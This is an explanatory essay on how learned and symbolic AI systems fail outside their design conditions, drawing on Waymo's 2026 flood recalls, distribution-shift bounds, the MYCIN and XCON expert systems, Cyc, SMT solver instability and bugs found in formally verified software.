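# How AI systems, learned and symbolic, fail outside the conditions they were built for

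## What does it mean to call an AI system brittle?

An AI system is brittle if it performs well on the cases its makers prepared it for but fails sharply on cases they did not. For example, on 20 April 2026 an empty driverless taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form on which Waymo notified the US road-safety regulator, the car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross "and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

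Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that seem to drive well on an ordinary day. According to the company's own figures, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, based on 170 million driverless miles. Even if that is right, it describes the roads and weather in which Waymo had chosen to operate. A system's domain is the range of cases it learned from, or that its authors wrote its rules for, and deep water on a fast road was outside the domain of these cars.

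### Learned and symbolic systems

A learned system gets its behaviour from data. Engineers pick an adjustable mathematical function, and a training program tunes it until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Most learned systems today are deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between these units. A language model is a deep network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use language models to answer questions, translate and write code.

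A symbolic system applies explicit rules or logic that people have written or checked. An expert system draws conclusions from if-then rules that its builders collected from specialists, such as doctors who diagnose infections. A theorem prover finds or checks proofs in a formal logic, where every step must follow from stated axioms.

People can read a symbolic system's reasoning, but they also have to supply most of its knowledge, as *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) observes. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2019) adds that collecting this knowledge from experts is expensive and error-prone, which keeps such systems small. Learned systems avoid this work but need very large training sets. The two also differ in when their behaviour is determined. Lohn's *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the example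 of automatic braking. In conventional software, the designer decides in advance how the car responds to each radar and speed reading, and reviewers can check the code against those decisions. A learned system's response is determined on the road, after testing has ended.

Many systems combine learned and symbolic parts. A self-driving car, for example, might use a network to label what the camera sees and a written rule to decide when to stop. In San Antonio, the labelling apparently worked, but the car still drove forward. Waymo left the cause blank on the form, so an outsider cannot tell whether a learned part or a written rule was responsible.

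### Three questions inside one word

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) calls an algorithm brittle when it "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". One of her examples is speech software that understands a caller from New York City but fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia.

The definition is usable, but it combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is how far performance falls. Speech software that goes from 5 wrong words in a hundred to 8 fits the wording, and so does software that goes from 5 to 60. The second is how suddenly performance falls. Errors might rise gradually as accents differ more from the New York accent, or stay flat and then jump. The third is whether the system signals the failure. When a phone line fails to recognize a sentence,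 it might ask the caller to repeat it, or it might book a flight to the wrong city.

Other writers emphasize different aspects of brittleness. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) places the failure "just beyond the boundaries of the expertise", which stresses its suddenness, and notes that the system may produce no outcome at all. It finds this problem both in the expert systems of the 1980s and in systems trained on large amounts of data. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) emphasizes unpredictable errors. Lohn adds a condition missing from Cummings's wording, that the system must work well inside its bounds, though he doubts that deep networks fit the usual description either inside or outside them. In the full sense, then, a brittle system does well inside its domain and fails sharply outside it, often without warning.

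A silent failure is a wrong output with no sign that anything is wrong. Waymo filed another recall in July 2026 because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists a failure to recognise the zone as one of the reasons. That failure is silent because software cannot warn about a construction zone it does not recognise. In San Antonio, the software did have a warning but the car continued anyway, so a warning helps only if something acts on it.

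In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) claims that current systems still give confident outputs on inputs they cannot reliably handle, and that making them larger does not reliably fix this. The book synthesizes existing work and reports no new experiments, so the claim needs support from other people's measurements.

A system can avoid failing silently by abstaining, which means declining to answer or handing over to a person when a case looks unfamiliar. Lohn writes that software can detect such a case by comparing the new input with the training inputs, checking how its confidence is spread over the possible answers, or examining quantities inside the network. In a car with a driver, the software can then hand over control. Lohn points out that this option becomes less available as automation increases, since there may be nobody to take the wheel.

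Waymo's interim fix was a cruder form of abstention. The company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was raised. A month later, a Waymo carrying an Atlanta journalist still drove through flooded streets several times and then left her stranded, and the company suspended service in six cities. By November it was shutting down Bay Area service ahead of forecast storms. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes a company blog post as saying, "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads". In this case, that knowledge came at least partly from people, as the city's mayor described days of conversations with Waymo about the forecast.

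Stopping is a safe response to a flood but a poor one at a busy junction. When the power failed in San Francisco in 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

### Four kinds of distribution shift

A distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built on and the cases it handles in use. Kriuk distinguishes four kinds of shift. In the notation used here, $x$ is an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ is the correct output, such as the name of the thing in it. $P(x)$ is how often an input occurs, and $P(y)$ is how often an answer is the correct one. The bar in $P(y \mid x)$ means "given", so $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely the answer $y$ is, given the input $x$.

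| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which inputs turn up, $P(x)$ | The right answer for each input, $P(y \mid x)$ | An app that learned dog breeds from daylight photographs gets photographs from dusk |
| Label shift | How common each answer is, $P(y)$ | What the cases behind each answer look like, $P(x \mid y)$ | A symptom checker tuned in summer runs in January, when flu is more common but feels the same |
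| Concept drift | The right answer for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$ | Often the inputs themselves | A program that learned rents in 2019 prices the same flat today |
| Adversarial shift | The inputs, because someone selects them to cause errors | Usually the right answers | A spammer respells words until the message gets past the filter |

Some of these changes are easier to detect than others. Photographs taken at dusk look different from those taken at noon, and software can measure the difference without knowing any correct answers. Concept drift can occur without any change in the inputs. When rents change, a flat still has the same floor area and postcode, so outdated estimates can be detected only by comparing them with actual rents. A system that abstains only when inputs look unfamiliar would keep giving those outdated estimates.

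Real cases do not always fit a single kind of shift. Cummings describes driverless cars that lose track of lane markings under snow, which is close to pure covariate shift because the snow changes how the lane looks but not where it is. The San Antonio flood is probably the same kind, since stopping was the right response to deep water both before and after 20 April. But a car's first winter in a new city might change how often it sees snow, how often it should brake and how other drivers behave, all in one week.

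### How much error a shift can add

There is a simple limit on the damage, and it covers all four kinds. Let $h$ be the system, $P$ the old distribution of cases and $Q$ the new one, where a case means an input together with its correct output. Score each case 0 if $h$ gets it right and 1 if $h$ gets it wrong. The average score is the 0-1 error, in other words the share of cases that $h$ gets wrong, and we can write it $\mathrm{err}_P(h)$ under the old distribution and $\mathrm{err}_Q(h)$ under the new. Then

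$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_P(h) + d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q).$$

The last term is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, a paper on whether general intelligence has a coherent definition, gives the standard formula:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \sup_{A}\, \lvert P(A) - Q(A) \rvert .$$

Here $A$ is any set of cases, and $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ are the shares of cases that fall in $A$ under the old and new distributions. The symbol $\sup$ (supremum) means the largest gap between these shares over all possible sets. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common.

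To prove the bound, let $F$ be the set of cases that $h$ gets wrong. The old error is $P(F)$ and the new error is $Q(F)$. Since $F$ is one of the sets over which the largest gap is taken, the gap between $Q(F)$ and $P(F)$ cannot exceed it.

Now take a system with 2% error. It moves to a place where 90% of the cases come from the old mix and the other 10% are of a kind on which it always fails. Its new error is

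$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 1.8\% + 10\% = 11.8\%.$$

The two distributions differ by at most 0.1, so the bound is 2% + 10% = 12%. The small difference arises because the new cases replaced a tenth of the old ones, including a tenth of the old mistakes.

Majumdar uses the same kind of mixture to show that a claim of general competence can hold for one set of tasks and fail for a slightly different one. The paper's conclusion that "arbitrarily small" shifts are enough is too strong, because its proof requires a shift larger than the failure rate the standard allows. If the limit is 5%, our 2% system exceeds it only once the cases it always fails make up just over 3% of the new mix.

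The bound gives only an upper limit on the error, which can be far above the true error. If half of the old cases are replaced with new ones that the system always gets right, the distance can be 0.5, so the bound allows 52% error even though the true error falls from 2% to 1%. Using the bound also requires knowing roughly what $Q$ looks like, and people who put a system into a new setting often don't know that.

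The average score does not help here. Before the move, the cases the system always fails were rare or absent, so they added almost nothing to the 2% error rate. Two systems can have that same error rate even if one makes scattered mistakes and the other has a complete blind spot for cases the test rarely includes. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* describes one cause of blind spots, shortcut learning, in which a network learns a statistical association that gives correct answers on the training data for the wrong reasons. If the shortcut and the real concept give the same answer on every test case, the score cannot distinguish them. The average is still misleading after the move. The system gets 98% right on nine-tenths of its cases and none right on the remaining tenth, so the overall figure of 88.2% does not describe its accuracy on either group.

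Abstaining can lower the error rate on the cases the system answers. If the system recognised all of the bad cases and declined to answer them, it would answer 90% of the time, and its error rate on those answers would return to 2%. If it recognised only half of the bad cases and raised no false alarms, it would answer 95% of the time, with an error rate of (1.8% + 5%) / 95%, or about 7.2%.

An opponent makes things worse by choosing the mix of cases. If the bad cases occur naturally once in a million, ordinary use will almost never expose them, and the 2% error rate will look sound for years. An opponent needs to find only one such case, such as a stop sign with a few stickers on it, and can then present it repeatedly. Majumdar proves that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average performance across all possible mixes equals the performance on the worst task, because a mix can consist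 entirely of that task. In our example, an opponent who controls a tenth of the cases raises the error rate to 11.8%, and one who controls all of them raises it to 100%.

### What plays the part of training data in a symbolic system

A rule base has no training distribution, but it does have a domain, the cases its designers foresaw. *Post-Selections in AI and How to Avoid Them* (2021) gives a formal account of failure outside that domain. People build a machine around a set of symbols $L$, but the world requires another set, $L'$, which only partly overlaps with it. The machine then fails unless a programmer supplies a translation from every symbol in $L'$ to one in $L$. For example, a set of medical rules may mention fever, cough and rash, while a patient's only complaint is a lost sense of smell. The program may find no matching rule and visibly return no answer, or a clerk may enter the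 complaint as "cough", the closest option on the menu, and cause a rule to fire on a false premise with no sign of error.

The people who wrote the rules did not draw the cases they foresaw at random or record how often each would occur, so there is no probability distribution $P$ from which to measure a distance. The boundary of the domain depends partly on what these people had in mind, and some of them may have left the project long ago.

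A theorem prover's axioms and its specification, the formal statement of what a system is supposed to do, play the role that the training distribution plays for a learned system. A correct proof covers every case that satisfies the axioms, so changing how often each case occurs cannot cause an error, and neither can an opponent who chooses among those cases. Failures can occur where the axioms are false of the world. Suppose a proof shows that a car's braking software will always stop it within 40 metres from a given speed, assuming the tyres grip as they do on dry asphalt. On ice the proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to the car. The specification can also fail to capture what people wanted. A car that meets the 40-metre requirement may still hit a pedestrian 30 metres away.

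## Why did expert systems fail outside their subject?

Expert systems show how written rules fail in cases their writers never had in mind. Researchers at Stanford University built one of the best known, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Its reasoning is simple enough to follow by hand, and they tested it against doctors.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

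MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative on a standard dye test, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*, a common gut bacterium.

MYCIN used backward chaining, starting from the question and working back to the facts. To identify an organism, it looked up every rule whose "then" part named an organism. The *Bacteroides* rule needed three facts, so each became a smaller question. If other rules could answer that question, the program tried them. Otherwise it asked the doctor, who could reply that the answer was unknown. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), two leading advocates of knowledge-based programs, describe this reasoning as simple and partly ad hoc in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. They attribute MYCIN's power to the content of its rules.

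The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), with 0 meaning no evidence either way. When two rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines their certainty factors like this:

$$CF = CF_1 + CF_2\,(1 - CF_1)$$

Suppose a second rule also points to *Bacteroides*, with strength 0.5. Then

$$CF = 0.6 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.$$

The first rule gives a certainty of 0.6, which is 0.4 short of full certainty. The second rule adds half of that 0.4, for a total of 0.8. Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same result, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8.

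The result looks like a probability, but nobody had counted how often such patients have *Bacteroides*. The formula also treats the two rules as separate evidence, so the certainty rises to 0.8 even if both depend on the same laboratory result.

### MYCIN against Stanford's doctors

MYCIN was very good inside its domain. Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested it on meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections.

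MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The people could use any reference book and take as long as they liked. Including the treatment each patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions rated them without knowing who had written which, or that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if it matched the specialist's own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

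| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases (of 10) in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
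| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so it is fair to say only that it matched the specialists. Its 65% approval rate is also better than it sounds, because the judges disagreed. In one case, four judges prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice.

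Yu and colleagues attribute part of the result to the program's thoroughness. Together, the prescribers failed seven times to cover a treatable cause, and five of those failures came from a case of tuberculous meningitis. A week of headache before admission was a subtle clue to that disease, and a program that runs through every relevant rule always checks for it.

All ten patients, however, had infectious meningitis. A doctor had already decided that each case belonged to MYCIN's subject, so the scores don't show how MYCIN would have handled a case outside it.

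### Why the rules apply anyway

Douglas Lenat led much of the later work on this problem. In his lecture *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, he said that if you asked MYCIN to help treat a broken bicycle, it would tell you what kind of meningitis the bicycle was most likely to have.

A similar story, about a medical program that diagnoses a rusty car with measles, goes back to Lenat's paper with Feigenbaum. In the original, which does not mention rust, a program for skin diseases is told about a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and concludes that the car has measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum offer this as an illustration of what a program "might" do, and do not report that anyone tested it. The bicycle story also seems to be a joke rather than an experiment.

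Still, it is easy to see how the mistake would happen. The user confirms that there are spots, then enters "reddish" for their colour and "10" for the patient's age. These answers satisfy a rule for measles, so the program diagnoses measles. No rule checks whether the patient is alive, because no doctor would think to mention that requirement.

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) shows that a rule contains much less information than a human reader sees in it. One example is the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "do you have X?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has X. This is nearly a truism to a person, but the names in it are labels with no further meaning to the program, so the rule could just as well be "if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, then conclude F002(B,C)". The program has no way to work out that patients sometimes lie, for instance about insanity in the family.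 Someone has to notice a wrong diagnosis, trace it to this rule and add an exception.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, discuss MYCIN as an example of programs that focus narrowly on one task. They observe that the knowledge in such programs often comes without any statement of its limits. A program can then fail silently, because it has no description of the cases its rules cover and so cannot abstain from the others.

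Certainty factors do not show when a case is outside a program's subject. MYCIN calculates them from the rules that apply, so a missing rule cannot lower the total. If a patient's headache and stiff neck come from bleeding around the brain, a program with rules only for infections can still compare possible infections and give one a certainty factor of 0.8. This error is harder to notice than a diagnosis of measles in a car because it looks like ordinary medical advice.

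A program can also have gaps in the middle of its subject. *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* looks back at medical programs of the 1970s that linked diseases directly to their signs, with no account of how the diseases cause the signs. Suppose one disease raises the level of some substance in the blood and another lowers it. A patient with both may have a normal reading, which the rules for each disease would count as evidence against that disease. To handle such patients, the program needs either a model of what the diseases do to the body or a rule for every combination of diseases, and 100 diseases already make 4,950 pairs.

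An expert system usually has no general knowledge to fall back on when its specialized rules don't apply. Lenat and Feigenbaum compare its competence to a high plateau that it falls off at the edge, and a person's to a wider plateau with a gentler slope. People also reach the limits of their expertise, but an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can draw on general electronics, then on experience with the manufacturer's other products, and can finally try turning the circuit off and on again.

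### XCON and the cost of a changing domain

Even if a rule base covers its domain well, the domain may change. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, used an expert system called XCON (originally R1) to turn customers' orders into complete specifications for its VAX computers. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, the company had first tried and failed to do this with a conventional program. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, saving an estimated $25 million a year.

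Keeping XCON that accurate took constant work. Soloway and colleagues (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that the system had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. Performance was still satisfactory, but the rules were getting harder to change, so Digital was rewriting the system in a new rule language.

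Changing a rule is hard partly because rules interact. Lenat and Feigenbaum warn that nobody can be sure in advance how a program will use the knowledge already in it. A system with 6,200 rules has about 19 million pairs of rules, and the maintainer has to know which pairs interact, although most never do.

Lenat and Feigenbaum optimistically estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that as many again would take a program much of the way to expertise. That may be right for a subject that doesn't change, but Digital had to pay every year to update a large part of XCON's knowledge.

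Collecting the knowledge was slow, a problem Lenat calls the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Experts leave things out when they explain how they work, so builders made a quick prototype, waited for it to give a wrong answer, asked the expert what had gone wrong and added a rule. A specialist called a knowledge engineer had to mediate between the expert and the machine, and Lenat guessed that there were perhaps twenty or thirty of them in the world.

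### Two remedies from the 1980s

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted the system to find its own rules. His "Escaping Brittleness" (1986) describes a classifier system, in which simple rules compete and the successful ones gain strength.

Suppose the sensors on a pump report whether it is hot, noisy and leaking, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. One rule has the condition `1##`, where `#` matches either value, and slows down any hot pump. Another has the condition `1#1` and switches off a pump that is hot and leaking. The report `101` matches both, and the more specific rule will usually win because specific rules can bid more. The report `110` matches only the general rule, which serves as a default. Rules that lead to good results gain strength, and a genetic algorithm makes new rules by recombining parts of strong ones.

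The general rules let the system act when no specific rule applies, much as the engineer can use general knowledge of electronics. But the designer still chooses what the sensors report. This system can't distinguish a pump that is hot because it is on fire from any other hot pump, so the default rule will slow it down. Holland's method also needs a signal of success or failure, which may come too late if the first unfamiliar case is dangerous.

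Genetic algorithms became a common tool for optimisation. Classifier systems remained a small research field, even after Stewart Wilson's XCS (1995) improved them by rewarding rules for predicting their results accurately. Most work on learning from data moved to other methods, especially neural networks.

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that expert systems lacked. Encyclopedias leave this knowledge out because readers already have it. For example, a person who reads that Wellington was saddened by Napoleon's death knows that Wellington outlived him. Lenat and colleagues planned to encode about 400 very different encyclopedia articles, along with the unstated facts behind each sentence. A larger team would then add about 30,000 more articles by copying and editing similar entries.

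The worked example uses the earlier rule about the doctor's question. Cyc requires the expert to link each term to something it already contains, so "patient" has to refer to a kind of person and a car would no longer qualify. The doctor's question becomes a kind of communication, which works only if each side understands the other and wants to tell the truth. By negating such conditions, Cyc can list ways the rule could fail before it leads to a wrong diagnosis. For example, the patient may have misunderstood, misremembered or lied.

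Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that building a broad enough knowledge base would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They expected the program to learn faster after that by reading than people could type in knowledge. Eleven years into the project, *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that about 100 person-years of work had produced roughly a million handwritten axioms, such as that you have to be awake to eat.

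Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions. Building it took around $200 million and 2,000 person-years, which is four times the money estimated in 1987, without adjusting for inflation, and ten times the labour. Cyc never reached the stage at which it would teach itself by reading. The company behind it survived on commercial and government work, but its known commercial products relied on ordinary expert-system methods. Because most of Cyc is private, outsiders have had little chance to measure whether its common-sense knowledge made programs fail less often at the edge of their subject.

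Lenat defended the approach until his death in 2023. That year he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, which argues that language models produce plausible text without reliable reasoning, and that Cyc can supply a chain of explicit steps that people can audit. They propose combining the two. Cyc's role would be more modest than the one Lenat planned in the 1980s, since a learned system would provide much of the breadth. The paper relies on argument and a description of Cyc, so it does not settle how well the combination would work.

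### Can people repair what they can read?

The best defence of expert systems is that people can read the rules. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes separate programs for explaining MYCIN's advice and updating its knowledge. A doctor who doubted a recommendation could ask to see the rules that had led to it. A companion program, TEIRESIAS, then helped the expert find and correct faulty rules.

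This is an advantage over a deep network, which has no single line that someone can correct. In the measles case, someone could use the record to find the rule about reddish spots and add the condition "the patient is a person", which would stop the rule from diagnosing measles in cars, bicycles or any other object. Written rules are still used for reasons like this in automated weapons and in diagnostic software, which researchers now compare with language models.

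But the repair starts only after somebody notices the error, and the record lists only the rules that applied, so it doesn't show which rules are missing. Every rule listed for the patient with bleeding around the brain might be medically sound. The list would help only a doctor who already suspected a different kind of illness, and that doctor would have less need of the program.

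## What does a theorem prover guarantee, and what can still go wrong?

A theorem prover's rules have no exceptions, unlike MYCIN's, which were generalisations from medical practice, any of which could fail for an unusual patient. But the prover's guarantee still depends on the axioms and specification that people give it.

### How a program checks a proof

A formal proof starts from axioms, which the prover accepts without proof. Inference rules determine which new lines may follow from earlier ones. Here are two axioms for adding whole numbers, where $S(n)$ means the number after $n$:

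$$\text{(A1)}\quad n + 0 = n \qquad\qquad \text{(A2)}\quad n + S(m) = S(n + m)$$

We also need two inference rules. Substitution lets us replace anything with its equal. Induction lets us conclude that a statement holds for every whole number if it holds for 0 and holds for $S(k)$ whenever it holds for a number $k$.

Now we can prove that $0 + n = n$ for every $n$. This differs from A1, where the 0 is on the other side of the plus sign.

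1. $0 + 0 = 0$, by A1 with $n = 0$.
2. Suppose that $0 + k = k$.
3. Then $0 + S(k) = S(0 + k)$, by A2 with $n = 0$ and $m = k$.
4. So $0 + S(k) = S(k)$, because line 2 lets us replace $0 + k$ with $k$.
5. Therefore $0 + n = n$ for every $n$, by induction from line 1 and lines 2 to 4.

The checker compares each line with the rule it cites. For line 3, it puts 0 and $k$ into A2 and confirms that the result matches the line symbol for symbol. If we had cited A1 for line 4, the checker would have rejected the line even though it is true, because A1 only covers a 0 on the right.

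A prover is sound if it accepts only statements that follow from its axioms. The prover here is sound because each rule leads only from true lines to true lines. If the axioms are true, every theorem proved from them is also true, however rare or unfamiliar it is. The five lines above cover even million-digit numbers that nobody has ever written down, whereas a network that learned addition from examples could go wrong on numbers longer than any in its training data.

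Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians, contains a lot of code that helps people find and write proofs. Users don't have to trust most of this code, because a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step. If a fault elsewhere produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it. *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a Scientific American article by a mathematician, gives the hypothetical example of a proof that arrives in the post from a stranger in Erode, India. Reading it closely would take hours, but if the stranger had written it in a suitable computer language, a proof assistant could check the logic.

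### Why a search can fail when the theorem is true

A program that rejected every proof would be sound, so soundness alone is not much use. A person or program also has to find the proof. If ten steps are possible at each point, a 20-step proof is one of $10^{20}$ sequences, and a search may run out of time before reaching it. The prover then in effect abstains, and the user can see that it failed because it returns no proof.

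Many programmers who verify software use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula. The formula can combine logic with arithmetic and other theories. To prove that every number above 2 is also above 1, a programmer asks the solver for a counterexample, an $x$ with $x > 2$ and $x \le 1$. If the solver answers "unsat", no counterexample exists and the property holds. The solver may instead find a counterexample, answer "unknown" or run out of time.

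Renaming $x$ to $y$ doesn't change whether the property is true, but it can change whether the solver finds a proof. In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens on 17,043 queries from six verified software projects. They changed each query in three ways that preserve its meaning: shuffling its assumptions, renaming its symbols and changing the seed for the solver's random choices. They tried 60 variants of each kind, with a limit of 60 seconds per variant.

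A query counted as stable if the solver proved at least 95% of its variants, and as unsolvable if it proved fewer than 5%. Queries in between counted as unstable, unless the successful runs took close to 60 seconds. Statistical tests reduced the risk of classifying a query on too little evidence.

With the newest version of Z3, a widely used solver, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. In the worst project, 5.0% were unstable, so about 100 queries might fail after someone changed some names. Raising the time limit to 150 seconds left the unstable share about the same in the two projects for which Zhou and colleagues plot the results.

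Updating the Z3 solver made three of the six projects notably less stable. Of the queries that were stable in a 2019 version, 285 became unstable in a 2020 version. Two small changes to how Z3 orders parts of a formula accounted for 192 of them.

Much of this instability seems repairable. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues propose that it often comes from fixable engineering faults rather than a theoretical limit. In a follow-up study, *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, the Mariposa researchers traced 78% of the instability to irrelevant context in the queries. One project in the original Mariposa study had only 4 unstable queries out of 1,755, after its developers did a lot of manual work to keep their proofs stable.

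The 2.6% is probably too low for software still under development, because Zhou and colleagues studied finished projects whose developers had usually fixed the most troublesome proofs. They also tested only Z3. The failures they measured waste programmers' time but do not make a false statement look proved.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of numbers and writes a specification that requires only that the output $y$ be in ascending order:

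$$y_i \le y_j \quad \text{for all positions } i < j.$$

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no pair of numbers that could be out of order. The prover rightly accepts the proof, even though the program turns [3, 1, 2] into [].

The programmer could add that the output must be as long as the input, but a program that returns [0, 0, 0] for [3, 1, 2] would still pass. A better requirement is that every number occurs as often in the output as in the input. For [3, 1, 2], the only sorted list that meets this requirement is [1, 2, 3]. Even this specification doesn't limit the running time, so a program that satisfies it could still be too slow to use.

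A specification can also be impossible to satisfy. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) gives the example of a function that searches part of a sequence and must return a position between two given ones, `beg` and `end`. No such position exists if `end` is `beg + 1`, which is easy to miss. Nobody had written the function yet, so the verifier took its specification as an assumption. If the program calls the function with such positions, that assumption leads to a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The verifier can then "prove" false claims about the code after the call.

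### Bugs in verified software

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined how much these gaps matter in practice in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers, and its developers had proved that the copies stay consistent in a specified sense. Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code and found 16 bugs.

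| Part of the system | What it does | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | Coordinate the servers | 0 | None |
| Shim layer | Connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment destroys saved data |
| Specification | Defines correct behaviour | 2 | A server may carry out a repeated request twice |
| Verification tools | Run the prover and report its result | 3 | A crash of the prover counts as success |

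The protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the researchers spent more than eight months on a search that included them. Users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The verified and unverified systems differ too much in size and use to compare their total bugs, and three prototypes are a small sample, but verification seems to have worked on the part it covered.

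Most of the bugs were in the shim layer, where the verified code relied on false assumptions. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. This is like the earlier example of the car whose braking proof assumed dry asphalt, except that here the false assumption was about the developers' own code.

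Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang, which people would notice. Others caused silent failures. If a Verdi server restarted and hit a temporary error while opening its saved data, it carried on without the data and answered requests as if earlier operations had never happened.

An attacker could exploit another bug in Verdi by putting a line break inside a request. The server treated the text after the break as a second command and sent back two answers to one request. From then on, each request got the answer to the one before it.

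Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet's code to show that its specification was incomplete. After the change, a server no longer recognised repeated requests, so a bank running on it could charge a customer twice if a payment request arrived twice. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. A prover can't settle that dispute, because it is about what the system should guarantee.

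Fonseca and colleagues turned this test into a general method. Their tool damages a program at random and checks whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification may be missing something. Replacing a sorting program with one that returns an empty list would likewise expose the weak specification above.

The worst bug in the tools was in IronFleet's build program, which stopped reading the prover's output at the line that gave the number of errors. When the prover crashed, that line could still show no errors, and the crash message came after it. The build program then accepted any code, including code that asserted a falsehood. So a user can see that a proof search failed only if every program between the prover and the user reports the failure.

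Solvers can also be wrong. Researchers look for these errors by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. For example, they can give the same formula to two solvers. If one returns "unsat" and the other returns values that supposedly satisfy the formula, they can substitute those values into the formula to see which solver is wrong. Fuzzing has exposed critical bugs in SMT solvers. A false "unsat" is especially serious because it makes faulty software look verified. One protection is for the solver to write out its proof so that a small, separate checker can confirm it.

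Verified compilers have had bugs too. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested 11 compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. The study found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness.

### Language models that write proofs

The newest provers combine learned and symbolic parts. A language model searches for a proof, and a program such as Lean checks whether it is valid.

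Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, describe one way to do this. The model receives the current state of the proof, meaning the facts available and the goals that remain, and suggests several next steps. Lean tries each one. A step may finish the proof, lead to a new state or cause an error, which ends that branch. The program then continues from the state with the highest score, where a state reached after $L$ steps has the score

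$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_L}{L^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability the model gave to the first step, and so on. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the search favours short proofs. Suppose every step has probability 0.5. With $\alpha = 0$, a two-step path scores −1.39 and an eight-step path −5.55, so the search tries the short path first. With $\alpha = 1$, both score −0.69.

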